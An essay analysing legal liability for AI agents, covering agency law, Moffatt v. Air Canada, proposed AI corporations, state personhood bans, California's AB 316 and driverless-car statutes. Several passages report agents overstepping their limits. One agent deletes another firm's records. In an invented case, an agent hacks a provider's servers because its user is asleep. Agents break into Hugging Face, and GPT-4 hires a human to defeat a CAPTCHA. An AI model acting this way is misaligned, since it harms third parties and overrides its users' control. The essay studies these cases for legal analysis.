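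APIs also provide less protection against agents that operate a mouse and keyboard, because those agents can use any website a person can. Desai and Riedl acknowledge this, but reply that the agents still have to pass the sites' identity checks. Those checks do more to stop criminals than to prevent honest mistakes, since a legitimate purchasing agent will have the password.

Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl also propose training them to be loyal to the user and to disclose whether they are acting on a user's behalf. Courts would not enforce these standards directly, but a developer that could show through testing that it had met them might earn some protection from liability.

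None of this requires software to become a legal person. Desai and Riedl oppose that step because they fear companies would use their software's separate legal identity to avoid paying for its mistakes. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot offered a discount the airline did not want to give. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

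### Developing the law case by case

Ball, who writes about AI policy and is not a lawyer, would let courts work out the details. In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a blog post presented as speculative, Ball argues that nobody can foresee enough of what AI agents will do to design a complete legal framework in advance. Agency law has developed through centuries of odd disputes. If a mover hits a parked car on the way to buy packing tape for a job and a lottery ticket for himself, a court can draw on earlier cases to decide whether the customer must pay.

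Ball treats AI agents as tools and, by default, holds users responsible for what their agents do, including any crimes the agents commit on their behalf. The exception is an agent that "wildly violates" the scope of its job. The user agreement, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the user's own prompts would define that scope. If someone asks for a plane ticket and the agent kidnaps an airline executive's son to get one, the user has a good defence. Ball would leave the large grey area between that case and an ordinary booking to courts or a specialised arbitration system.

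This combination avoids most of the problems with treating software as a legal agent, because it keeps the user responsible in ordinary cases and uses agency law only in unusual ones. Developing the law gradually also lets judges see real incidents before they settle on a rule.

The weak point is the definition of scope. Developers write the user agreement and the standing instructions, so they could describe an agent's job so broadly that almost nothing would count as a wild violation. Outsiders normally see neither document, nor the user's prompts. Apparent authority exists to protect people in that position, but the post doesn't discuss it. Developing rules case by case is also slow, and many disputes will settle before a court can give useful guidance. A five-person firm deciding this year how to set up its purchasing agent gets little help from a rule that might emerge from litigation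 in ten years.

### The $40,000 order

If a court treated the purchasing agent as a human buyer, actual authority would depend on what the buyer reasonably believed. This looks like the firm's easiest point, because the order was for eight times its $5,000 limit, but the buyer misread a page. If the page was so confusing that a careful person would have taken the total to be $4,000, the supplier could argue that the buyer reasonably thought the order was within the limit. A court could ask a human buyer about that belief, but with software it would have to ask how a reasonable person would have read the page, and then decide whether that standard suits a program.

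Apparent authority depends on how the firm has behaved towards the supplier. If it had paid for large orders from the same account before and never mentioned a limit, the supplier could reasonably assume that this order was authorized. If the firm normally spent $3,000 a month, an order for $40,000 should have made the supplier suspicious. The claim would probably have failed if the firm had told the supplier about the limit beforehand.

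The firm could still owe the full $40,000 if it discovers the mistake and then starts selling the goods, because it will probably have ratified the order. It should instead tell the supplier promptly that it rejects the order and set the goods aside.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act would make most of this analysis unnecessary. The result is the same as when the AI agent is treated as a tool, and the $5,000 instruction is an internal matter for the firm.

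| Route | What the supplier has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The buyer reasonably believed that the firm wanted this order | Firm probably wins, unless the page was very misleading |
| Apparent authority | The firm's own conduct made the order look authorised | Depends on past orders and on whether the supplier knew of the limit |
| Ratification | The firm learned the facts and accepted the goods | Firm owes the full price |
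| Electronic-transactions rule | The firm's program placed the order | Firm owes the full price, unless it has a defence such as a mistake known to the supplier |

If a human buyer lacked any authority, the supplier could normally claim against the buyer personally. The supplier can't claim against an AI agent, so if a court found that the agent lacked authority, the supplier would have to absorb the loss or try to show that the firm or the developer was careless. This is a strong reason to prefer the electronic-transactions rule for contracts. The firm chose the software and could have capped its spending, while the supplier only received an order.

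Agency law is less helpful to the third company, which lost $100,000 when the agent deleted its records. Apart from an employer's vicarious liability, the Restatement makes a principal liable for a wrong that the agent had actual authority to commit or that the principal later ratified. The firm had not authorized the deletion and did not ratify it. The company could still sue the firm for selecting or supervising the agent carelessly, as it could sue an employer. Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warns that tying liability to control would reward users for leaving their AI agents alone. The rule on careless supervision reduces that danger, because failing to control an agent can be negligent.

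### Rules for delegating to an AI agent

Even if courts never treat software as a legal agent, agency law suggests how a firm should authorise it. Written limits, like those in a job description, define a human buyer's actual authority and support a claim against a buyer who ignores them. Software also needs a mechanism that enforces the limits, such as a payment card that declines any charge above $5,000.

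The limits should also name the approved suppliers, set an end date for the agent's access, and cover handing work to other agents or to people. In one test, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out of websites. The Restatement allows a legal agent to appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. A firm could sensibly adopt this rule without the emergency exception, because it is hard to predict what an AI agent will treat as an emergency.

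A private limit does little to stop a supplier from relying on appearances, so the firm should notify outsiders. It could write to its regular suppliers or have each order state the agent's maximum. It should write again if it lowers the limit or withdraws the agent, since a supplier that has dealt with the agent before may reasonably assume that nothing has changed. Notice also helps under the electronic-transactions rule. A $40,000 order would still be the firm's, but a supplier that knew about a $5,000 cap would struggle to argue that it took the order at face value.

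The agent might also have to reveal that it is software. Desai and Riedl note that agency law does not require this, but they favour disclosure because it would let a business see whether a particular AI agent's orders tend to end in returns or disputed payments, and refuse them if so. Amazon has already sued Perplexity over shopping agents that allegedly passed for human customers.

Finally, the agent should ask for confirmation of purchases above a threshold. Asking about every purchase would encourage the owner to approve requests without reading them. Desai and Riedl suggest that before an irreversible step the agent should explain how it has understood the task, so that the user can correct any misunderstanding. A message listing the goods, the quantities and the total would give the firm's owner a chance to notice an error.

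An agent that misreads a $40,000 total as $4,000 will not ask for approval, so the threshold check should use the amount that the supplier or the payment company is about to charge. The check should also add up orders over a day or a week, or the agent could place eight orders of $5,000 without reaching the limit. Deletions cost nothing, so the firm needs a separate rule requiring approval before the agent deletes anything it did not create.

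## The AI agent as an actor in its own right

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. According to the site's chatbot, travellers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt paid full price, applied for the discount, and learned that the airline never gave it after a trip. The chatbot had linked to a page that stated the rule correctly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

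The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Rivers rejected the argument, writing that it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That phrase was Rivers's paraphrase, but it has become famous as something the airline said. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences, repeats a news report that attributes it to the airline.

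The argument should have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. Air Canada's check-in staff are separate legal entities and responsible for their own actions, but the airline is still liable when they carelessly mislead a customer while doing their jobs.

Rivers found the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, rather than holding it automatically liable for the chatbot's error. The airline had given him no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, suggests that evidence of training and testing might have supported a defence that the airline had taken reasonable care even though the answer was wrong. Sookman also reports that the airline had not built the chatbot with AI, so the case is a weaker precedent for AI agents than its fame suggests. It mostly confirms an older rule about ordinary programs.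 In 1972, an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, reasoning that a computer operates only as its human programmers direct. That reasoning is harder to apply to software that selects its own steps.

### Cause, blame and legal status

People who argue that "the AI did it" may mean that the AI caused the harm, that it is to blame for the harm, or that it is a legal person.

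The easiest claim to accept is that an AI agent can cause harm. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database caused the loss in the ordinary sense, as a storm causes a flood. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when an object causes harm, the law normally traces the harm back to a person, such as the object's maker or an animal's owner. If there is no such person, the event is an "act of God" and the victim bears the loss. Accepting that an agent caused harm therefore doesn't settle who should pay for it.

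Blame requires someone who owed a duty and failed to meet it. Legal personhood is a separate matter, because a legal person is any entity that can hold rights, owe duties, sue and be sued. A corporation is a legal person even though it has no mind. A two-year-old is also a legal person, but courts rarely blame children that young.

The airline's argument in *Moffatt* depended on the chatbot being the cause, the culprit, a legal person and the only one responsible. Only the last claim would free a company from liability, and it does not follow from the other three.

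Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law recognises rights that human beings have because of what they are, whereas it creates corporations, mainly to organise responsibility among people. Rivers with legal personality belong with corporations, because an organisation of people acting in relation to the river holds the rights. Proposals to make AI agents pay for harm nearly always concern the kind of personhood that the law creates. They do not depend on whether software is conscious, although legislators often debate liability and consciousness together.

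Courts have occasionally directed proceedings at things, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). This form only allows a court to decide who owns goods when their owner is absent or unknown, and does not imply that the goods are at fault. An equivalent procedure could let a court seize the cryptocurrency wallet of an AI agent with no known owner, without treating the agent as a person.

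### Proposals for legal status

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of handling harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register. It also asked the Commission to consider, as a long-term possibility, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The Commission did not propose such a status. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its position, and its resolution on AI liability stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

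*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a more developed proposal. It begins with an imagined case set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Before anyone can decide who is liable, somebody has to work out how many agents there were and which one did what.

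Arbel and colleagues divide this into two problems. The first, "thin" identity, is connecting an agent's action to a responsible human. The second, "thick" identity, is telling agents apart as lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent that caused the harm.

One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own but AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would recognise an action as the corporation's only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. Because the law would require identifiable human owners, anyone harmed by a certified action could trace it to a person.

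The corporation's money is supposed to solve the problem of thick identity. Whatever its goals, an AI agent needs money to buy computing power. A managing agent that shared its certificate carelessly might let another agent spend the corporation's money on something else, so it would have a reason to choose its subordinates carefully and monitor them. Corporations whose managing agents failed to do this would run out of money and disappear. The survivors would behave like single actors with stable goals, and would avoid causing harm because paying damages would reduce the resources they need.

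This is a prediction about how future agents will respond to incentives, and it depends on their having lasting goals and understanding what threatens them. The argument applies better to an agent that breaks into a network to complete its task than to the purchasing agent, which overspent because it misread a page. Liability might still lead a managing agent to have a second agent check large orders.

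The case for registering a human owner is stronger, but registration does not require corporate status. Car registration links every vehicle to a keeper without making the car a legal person. Corporate status adds a pool of money that belongs to the agent's operation and that victims can claim against.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents*, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed in 2026 to let AI agents own and manage their own corporations and bear responsibility for them. An A-corp is traceable because it always has a human owner, which Milei's proposal removes. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody can hold an AI agent accountable, since it has no money to lose and no body to imprison.

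Lawmakers could answer the point about money by requiring the agent to hold some. The blog post introduces an essay, co-written with Sonia Farrell Pearson, that considers capital requirements for "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or organisation. An agent might be untethered because its owner has died, its creator is in North Korea, or its formal owner is a shell company with no assets. Such agents closely resemble the ownerless wolves in Harvard's canine framework. A capital requirement would be hard to enforce because a regulator that cannot find anyone responsible for an agent cannot order anyone to fund it. The requirement would have to work through banks, exchanges and computing providers, which could refuse to serve an agent without proof of funds.

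### Objections to legal status

The best-known objection to giving AI agents legal personality is that people would use it to protect themselves. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this objection in 2017. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) cites their warning that powerful human interests could exploit synthetic persons, and adds that AI personhood could insulate people from liability for what they create, as corporate personhood does now.

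The collapse of the International Tin Council shows how this can happen with a conventional legal person. Governments had created the Council to stabilise the price of tin, and it ran out of money in October 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers. The creditors sued the member governments. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. The governments later settled for part of the amount, though the ruling did not require them to. An AI agent with legal personality and no money could leave its creditors in the same position, but with no member governments that might be embarrassed into settling.

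Shruti Rajagopalan objects to legal personhood for AI agents on enforcement grounds, and the abstract on Marginal Revolution describes it as neither necessary nor sufficient. Rajagopalan distinguishes deployments where one company builds and runs the agent, where the developer and deployer are different but known, and where neither can be identified. In the third case, existing doctrines such as negligence and product liability fail at different points, but always because there is no responsible person to hold liable. Making the agent a legal person would give the claimant a defendant to name, but no representative to question, assets to seize or way to stop the agent.

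Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the regulation of aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. The proposal combines registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, records covering the agent's whole life, and a power to suspend it. These measures would do much of what an A-corp does while keeping liability with people and existing companies.

Both objections are convincing against legal personality alone, which is roughly what the 2017 resolution suggested, though it also mentioned insurance. They are less convincing against the A-corp, which has a human owner and can hold assets. But Arbel and colleagues would hold the owner responsible only where the owner could reasonably have prevented the harm. If the owner was careful and the A-corp can't pay, the victim would still go uncompensated, as under negligence. Whether victims are compensated in such cases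 would therefore depend on how much money the law requires owners to put into the A-corp.

Alexander and colleagues give a different reason to keep the question open. They argue that treating every future AI system as an object could make the law incoherent, for instance if people try to marry companion robots or leave them property. This may become a serious problem, but it has little to do with who should pay when an agent makes a mistake ordering stock.

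### State laws denying personhood

Several American states have decided AI's legal status in advance. The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) provided that artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Liebman's history of the law shows that AI was a secondary concern. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about robot brothels, trees that own themselves and an orangutan with legal rights, and worried that groups were using personhood to stop people exploiting natural resources.

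The original Idaho bill denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that cover humans and, arguably, corporations. The final text therefore refers to nonhuman animals, and protects corporations and other entities that the state recognised before 1 July 2022. That date could matter if Idaho ever wanted to create A-corps. An A-corp would be a corporation run by AI rather than an AI with personhood, but as a new type of entity it could not rely on the clause that protects the old ones. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the status of corporations that AI operates.

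Utah's law has a broader effect because its ban on AI personhood covers duties as well as rights. A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, and the Utah Legislature (2024) defined personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or another legal person. A Utah court therefore could not hold an AI agent liable, so a company could not point to the agent as a separate defendant.

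Other states have amended definitions. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from its code's definition of "person", as FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists among the sponsors' reasons companies appointing robots as chief executives and candidates trying to run chatbots for public office. Liebman points out that North Dakota legislators removed a ban on AI personhood from their bill before passing it, although the state often appears in lists of those with a ban. The bill as passed contains a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes.

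Some bills go beyond legal status and address whether AI systems are conscious. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, quotes an Ohio bill under which no AI system counts as conscious or self-aware, and a Missouri bill that declares AI systems "non-sentient entities". Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering them if the science changes. He suggests a ten-year limit or a review triggered by a finding from a body such as the National Academies.

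Legislators also worry that companies will blame their software. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wanted to prevent companies from shifting blame for accidents onto AI. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, he compared AI to a hammer, which has no rights. The Oklahoma House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It does not appear to have become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) lists a statute on AI in schools among the state's few AI measures and reports that Maynard may bring back some of his other ideas.

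A personhood ban only partly addresses that concern. It prevents a company from naming the agent as a defendant, but it does not make the company liable. If the developer and the deployer were both careful, an injured third party in Utah is no better off than before the ban. The company can still argue that it did nothing wrong because the agent's behaviour was a complete surprise. The bans have changed little so far, since no American court had recognised an AI as a person. They would matter more if a state with a ban later wanted to try something like the A-corp, because it would first have to amend or work around that ban.

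### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law does not change the AI's legal status.

The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that this wording would keep out any evidence about how the AI behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final version allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of another person or entity.

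The statute probably changes the outcome of few cases. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, and cited only Air Canada's failed attempt. One of the bill's sponsors wrote to the governor that it clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be (University of San Diego, 2025). Another supporter noted that it does not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. The statute may be most useful with juries, since some mock jurors have assigned fault to an AI system when researchers let them.

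A developer can no longer plead that the agent acted on its own, but can still plead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. These defences are hard to separate, because the same logs and expert witness might support both. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers cannot foresee.

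The distinction between an autonomy defence and a foreseeability defence still seems useful. If autonomy were a defence, the court could end its inquiry once it found that the agent had chosen the harmful step. Under a foreseeability defence, the court has to ask what the company knew about the agent, how it tested the agent and what access it allowed. Those are facts about people's decisions, and the plaintiff can contest them.

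A defendant might also call the AI an entity and invoke the clause about the fault of "any other person or entity". The ban on the autonomy defence should defeat this argument, which is the same defence in different words. A law like Utah's would defeat it more plainly. Such a law complements the ban because it keeps the agent from being made a defendant, while the ban stops the actual defendants from using the agent's independence as an excuse.

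### California's suit against OpenAI

A suit that California filed on 16 November 2026 may test the foreseeability defence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

As Marginal Revolution notes, OpenAI both created and used the agents, so it cannot make the common argument that a deployer misused them. It could argue that AB 316 does not apply, because the statute covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff is the state, while the most obvious victim was Hugging Face. A court might read the phrase more broadly, or find that the state suffered harm itself. Whether AB 316 applies would matter little if the court accepted that the break-in was foreseeable, because the agents' independence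 would then count against OpenAI as a reason it should have supervised them more closely.

Federal officials also favour lawsuits over new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports doubts about whether existing law makes them liable. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that current law might hold no one liable.

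An AI agent can cause an intrusion but cannot commit a crime, and the people behind it may not have intended one. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a planned bill that would deny AI personhood and stop anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. Under such a law, if the crime requires intent, prosecutors would still have to prove that some person had it.

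Civil liability is easier to extend because it need not depend on intent. Stanciuc describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill as making developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Such a strict rule makes it unnecessary to decide whether the agent was an actor, since the developer is liable either way.

### When the driver is a machine

Traffic law is a useful test of whether calling a machine an actor changes who pays. Traffic rules apply to a driver or operator, and a fully automated car has no human in that role. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket.

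Some American states treat the software as the driver. Florida's statute on autonomous vehicles, section 316.85, deems the automated driving system to be the operator whenever it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. This protects a sleeping passenger from a traffic charge, but the software cannot pay a fine because it has no money. Texas's 2017 law, more practically, treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law, so a person or company is responsible for violations.

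Tennessee's Automated Vehicles Act, also from 2017, comes closest to using the label to allocate losses. When the system is fully engaged and the owner has used it reasonably and followed the manufacturer's instructions, the Act treats the system as the driver in deciding whether the owner is liable for an accident. The owner can therefore defend a claim by arguing that the system was driving. But the Act leaves product liability and the common law in place, so the injured person can still sue the manufacturer. The label can shift the loss from one human or corporate defendant to another, but not to the machine.

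Tennessee now treats software as a possible driver but not as a person. These positions are consistent because "driver" is a role within a particular set of rules, while a person can hold rights and owe duties generally. The example shows that a legislature can give a machine a legal role without giving it legal status.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible instead. The government can authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if there is an "authorised self-driving entity", likely to be the manufacturer or the software developer. That company must have good repute and adequate finances, and it is responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Regulators can fine the company or restrict the authorisation. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible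 for matters such as insurance.

An injured pedestrian's initial compensation comes through the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, not the 2024 Act. Under the 2018 Act, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, who does not need to prove who or what the driver was, or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

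| Law | Who or what has the driver's role | Where an injured person looks for money |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | The driving system | Ordinary claims against the owner, operator or manufacturer |
| Texas (2017) | The owner of the driving system | Ordinary claims, with a company easier to identify |
| Tennessee | The driving system, if the owner used it properly | More likely the manufacturer than the vehicle's owner |
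| Britain | No driver while the car drives itself; a named company is responsible for its driving | The vehicle's insurer, which can then claim against others |

The wording changed who gets a ticket, and in Tennessee it may change which defendant pays. Britain's insurance rule makes a larger difference to victims, but it predates the 2024 Act by six years and would work however the car was described. Since July 2026, California law has let police send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, without deciding whether the software is a driver.

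### The restocking order

The firm's purchasing agent placed the $40,000 order and made the deletion that cost the third company $100,000, causing both losses, but under current law it has no further part in the dispute. The supplier claims against the firm under the contract, and the third company has to show that the firm, the developer or the operator of the shared system was careless. In California, neither the firm nor the developer could defend itself by arguing that the agent deleted the records autonomously. Each could still argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, or that the operator should never have let one customer's account erase another's data.

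If a legislature made the agent a legal person and did nothing else, the third company could sue the agent and win but would collect nothing. The firm would argue that the agent was now the proper defendant. If the court treated the agent as the firm's employee, that argument should fail for the same reason Air Canada's did. The agent's status would then help the third company, because the firm could no longer argue that software cannot commit a legal wrong. Legal personality would protect the firm only if the statute also made the agent solely responsible, or if courts treated the agent as an independent contractor.

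An A-corp would change more. Suppose the firm had set one up to do its purchasing, put $30,000 into it, and taken reasonable care. The A-corp placed the order in its own name, so it would owe the supplier $40,000. If it were also liable for the deletion, it would owe the third company $100,000. If the creditors shared the $30,000 in proportion to their claims and the supplier could not take back the goods, the supplier would get about $8,600 and the third company about $21,400.

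| Status of the purchasing agent | Supplier's $40,000 | Third company's $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Object, as now | Firm probably pays | Paid by whichever company was careless; otherwise no compensation |
| Legal person without assets, solely responsible | Nothing | Nothing |
| Legal person employed by the firm | Firm pays if the agent had authority | Firm pays if the deletion was within the scope of the job |
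| A-corp holding $30,000, with a careful owner | About $8,600 | About $21,400 |

The supplier could partly protect itself before accepting a large order by checking what the A-corp owns, asking for payment in advance or demanding a guarantee from the firm. The third company had no such chance, because it never agreed to deal with the agent. This is a familiar weakness of limited liability, made worse here because the firm could set up a thinly funded A-corp for each risky task.

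The A-corp has one advantage over treating the agent as an object. Unlike software today, it could be the firm's legal agent. If it bought on the firm's behalf and exceeded its authority, the supplier could claim against it directly, and the firm could sue it for breaking the $5,000 limit. Neither could recover more than the A-corp's assets and insurance would cover.

A legislature that wanted to permit A-corps should therefore base the minimum funding or insurance on both the amount an agent may spend and the harm it could do with its permissions. The purchasing agent had a budget of $5,000, but its power to delete other companies' records exposed them to a loss 20 times as large. Removing that power would cost the firm less than insuring against the loss.

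## Rules that assign duties without a metaphor

Taking away the purchasing agent's power to delete other companies' records makes sense whether the agent is a tool, an employee or a legal person. The case for removing it depends only on who can do so and how much harm that would prevent. Some lawyers would write liability rules the same way, based on who controlled the agent, who could foresee the harm, who benefited and who could have prevented the loss, without first deciding what an AI agent resembles.

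The simplest such rule assigns responsibility to one party in advance. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm is fully responsible for it, regardless of fault. It therefore proposes that anyone who deploys an AI model be liable for the model's actions as if they had acted themselves. This rule suits a company like OpenAI, which builds and runs its own models, better than a five-person firm, which can cap its agent's spending but cannot retrain a model that ignores instructions. Most other proposals consider what each of several parties could have done.

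### Alice's midnight booking

IMDA's working group tried this method on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent built by Company Y. A cloud provider, Z, hosts a document with her contact and card details, which the agent can open. Whenever she gives the agent a task, she tells it to ask her before doing anything with serious consequences. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other people's files, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves.

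The group listed what each party controlled and what reasonable care might have required of it:

| Party | What it controlled | What care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and built-in safeguards | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose known weaknesses |
| Tool provider | The software that clicked and typed in the browser | Perhaps block sites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked properly |
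| Company Y | The agent's design, testing and approval features | Test for unsafe behaviour; give users a way to oversee the agent |
| Alice | Her instructions and how closely she watched | Whatever a reasonable non-technical user would do |
| Z | The security of its own servers | Industry-standard protection, and perhaps measures aimed at agents |

Z and the people whose files leaked would also have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the possible defendants could foreseeably hurt these claimants. But Singapore law also requires a sufficiently close relationship between claimant and defendant, which Z and Company Y may not have had. If Y owed a duty to everyone its agent might reach, it would owe one to the whole world. One reply is that companies like Y intend their products for mass use and can fix them with updates,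 so they should have outsiders in mind.

The claimants would then have to prove carelessness. Alice seems the least promising defendant, since she had told the agent to ask and could hardly watch it all night. The agent's written reasoning also helps her. The agent noted that the break-in was serious enough to need her approval, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up, so a better instruction would probably have made no difference. However, a model's written reasoning does not always accurately explain why it acted.

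In May 2026, the group thought that even a careless defendant could arguably escape liability if hacking was too remote a consequence of running errands. That argument has been weaker since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although they did so during an evaluation and not on an ordinary errand. The group also accepted that the break-in in Alice's case might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care. Negligence law would then leave the victims with their losses. For such losses, the group suggested asking, among other things, whether the parties that bear the risk also benefit from the agent.

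Under strict liability, the law could name a group of companies, such as the model developer and Company Y, and let victims such as Z claim from any of them without having to find the error in the agent's training or design. The companies would then divide the bill according to how much control each had. Because agreeing on the shares could take a long time, the law could require one company to pay first, because it has the money or because it was closest to the harm.

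Some members objected that companies would face open-ended claims and that careful developers would pay as much as careless ones. Others replied that the careful developers had also released agents they knew to be unpredictable. Possible compromises include a cap on damages, a restriction to high-risk uses and a limit on how many steps can separate the agent from the victim. The group recommended none of them.

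### Autonomy in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took a firmer position in July 2026 in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how the law treats AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind judges but may well influence them. Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

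The taskforce distinguishes between a person misusing an AI system and a system acting autonomously. A knife maker is not normally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's decision breaks the causal link between the sale and the injury. An AI developer will usually have the same defence against claims over criminal misuse, unless the product was obviously dangerous and lacked safeguards, or the developer should have stopped the misuse. Treating a system's autonomous act as a human decision could leave nobody responsible, even though the two look rather alike. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce therefore thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, explains that the more a system can do without people, the more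 likely its developer is to be liable. A company would therefore gain little in an English court by stressing its agent's independence.

Much depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of act, just as negligence claims depend on how broadly it describes the type of harm. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) considers personal injury claims in which a developer argues that the path from agent to harm was too novel or complex to foresee. Abungu thinks accepting this argument would misplace responsibility.

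Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, adds that AI systems' behavior differs from people's in unexpected ways, so the law should not expect ordinary users to foresee the harm. Developers could foresee more if they investigated, but they now have little incentive to. Rane would judge each party by how responsibly it acted on what it knew of the system's tendencies. Such a test should also count what a developer ought to have discovered, or it would reward ignorance, as New York's old rule for dog owners did.

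English law has some stricter duties. According to Mills & Reeve, a hospital trust cannot avoid liability for a defective AI diagnostic tool by blaming the supplier. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that supplying software updates could help show that an application's developer owes a duty of care, an argument similar to the one against Company Y. But English product liability mainly covers AI built into physical goods, so when nobody is at fault the victim usually bears the loss, as in Singapore.

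Colorado's 2026 law divides responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault. Under a rule of this kind, if the developer was 70% at fault for a $100,000 loss, it would pay $70,000 and the deployer would pay $30,000. The rule is fair to defendants, but a court has to compare very different failings, such as a weakness in a model's training and a badly chosen setting. The rule also assigns no responsibility if neither company was at fault.

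### Evidence of fault in the agent's records

Several scholars look for evidence of fault in the records that agents leave. Yao would classify the harmful step by how it relates to the user's plan:

- Pure tool use. The user controls every step, as with a search engine, and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- Collaborative planning. The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, as with the Davos sponsorship. Alternatively, the AI gives advice and a person acts on it, as when American lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.
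- Autonomous drift. The agent pursues an aim that the user never set or approved.

A court would distinguish collaborative planning from drift by reading the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, outputs, tool calls and approvals. It would ask whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harm, whether the agent had permission for the harmful step, and whether it took a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without asking for confirmation. A step that served the user's goal counts as collaborative planning even if the user would have forbidden it. A single incident can include both collaborative planning and drift.

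The company most likely to face a claim often controls the log. Yao would therefore let courts hold missing or selective records against whichever company was responsible for keeping them.

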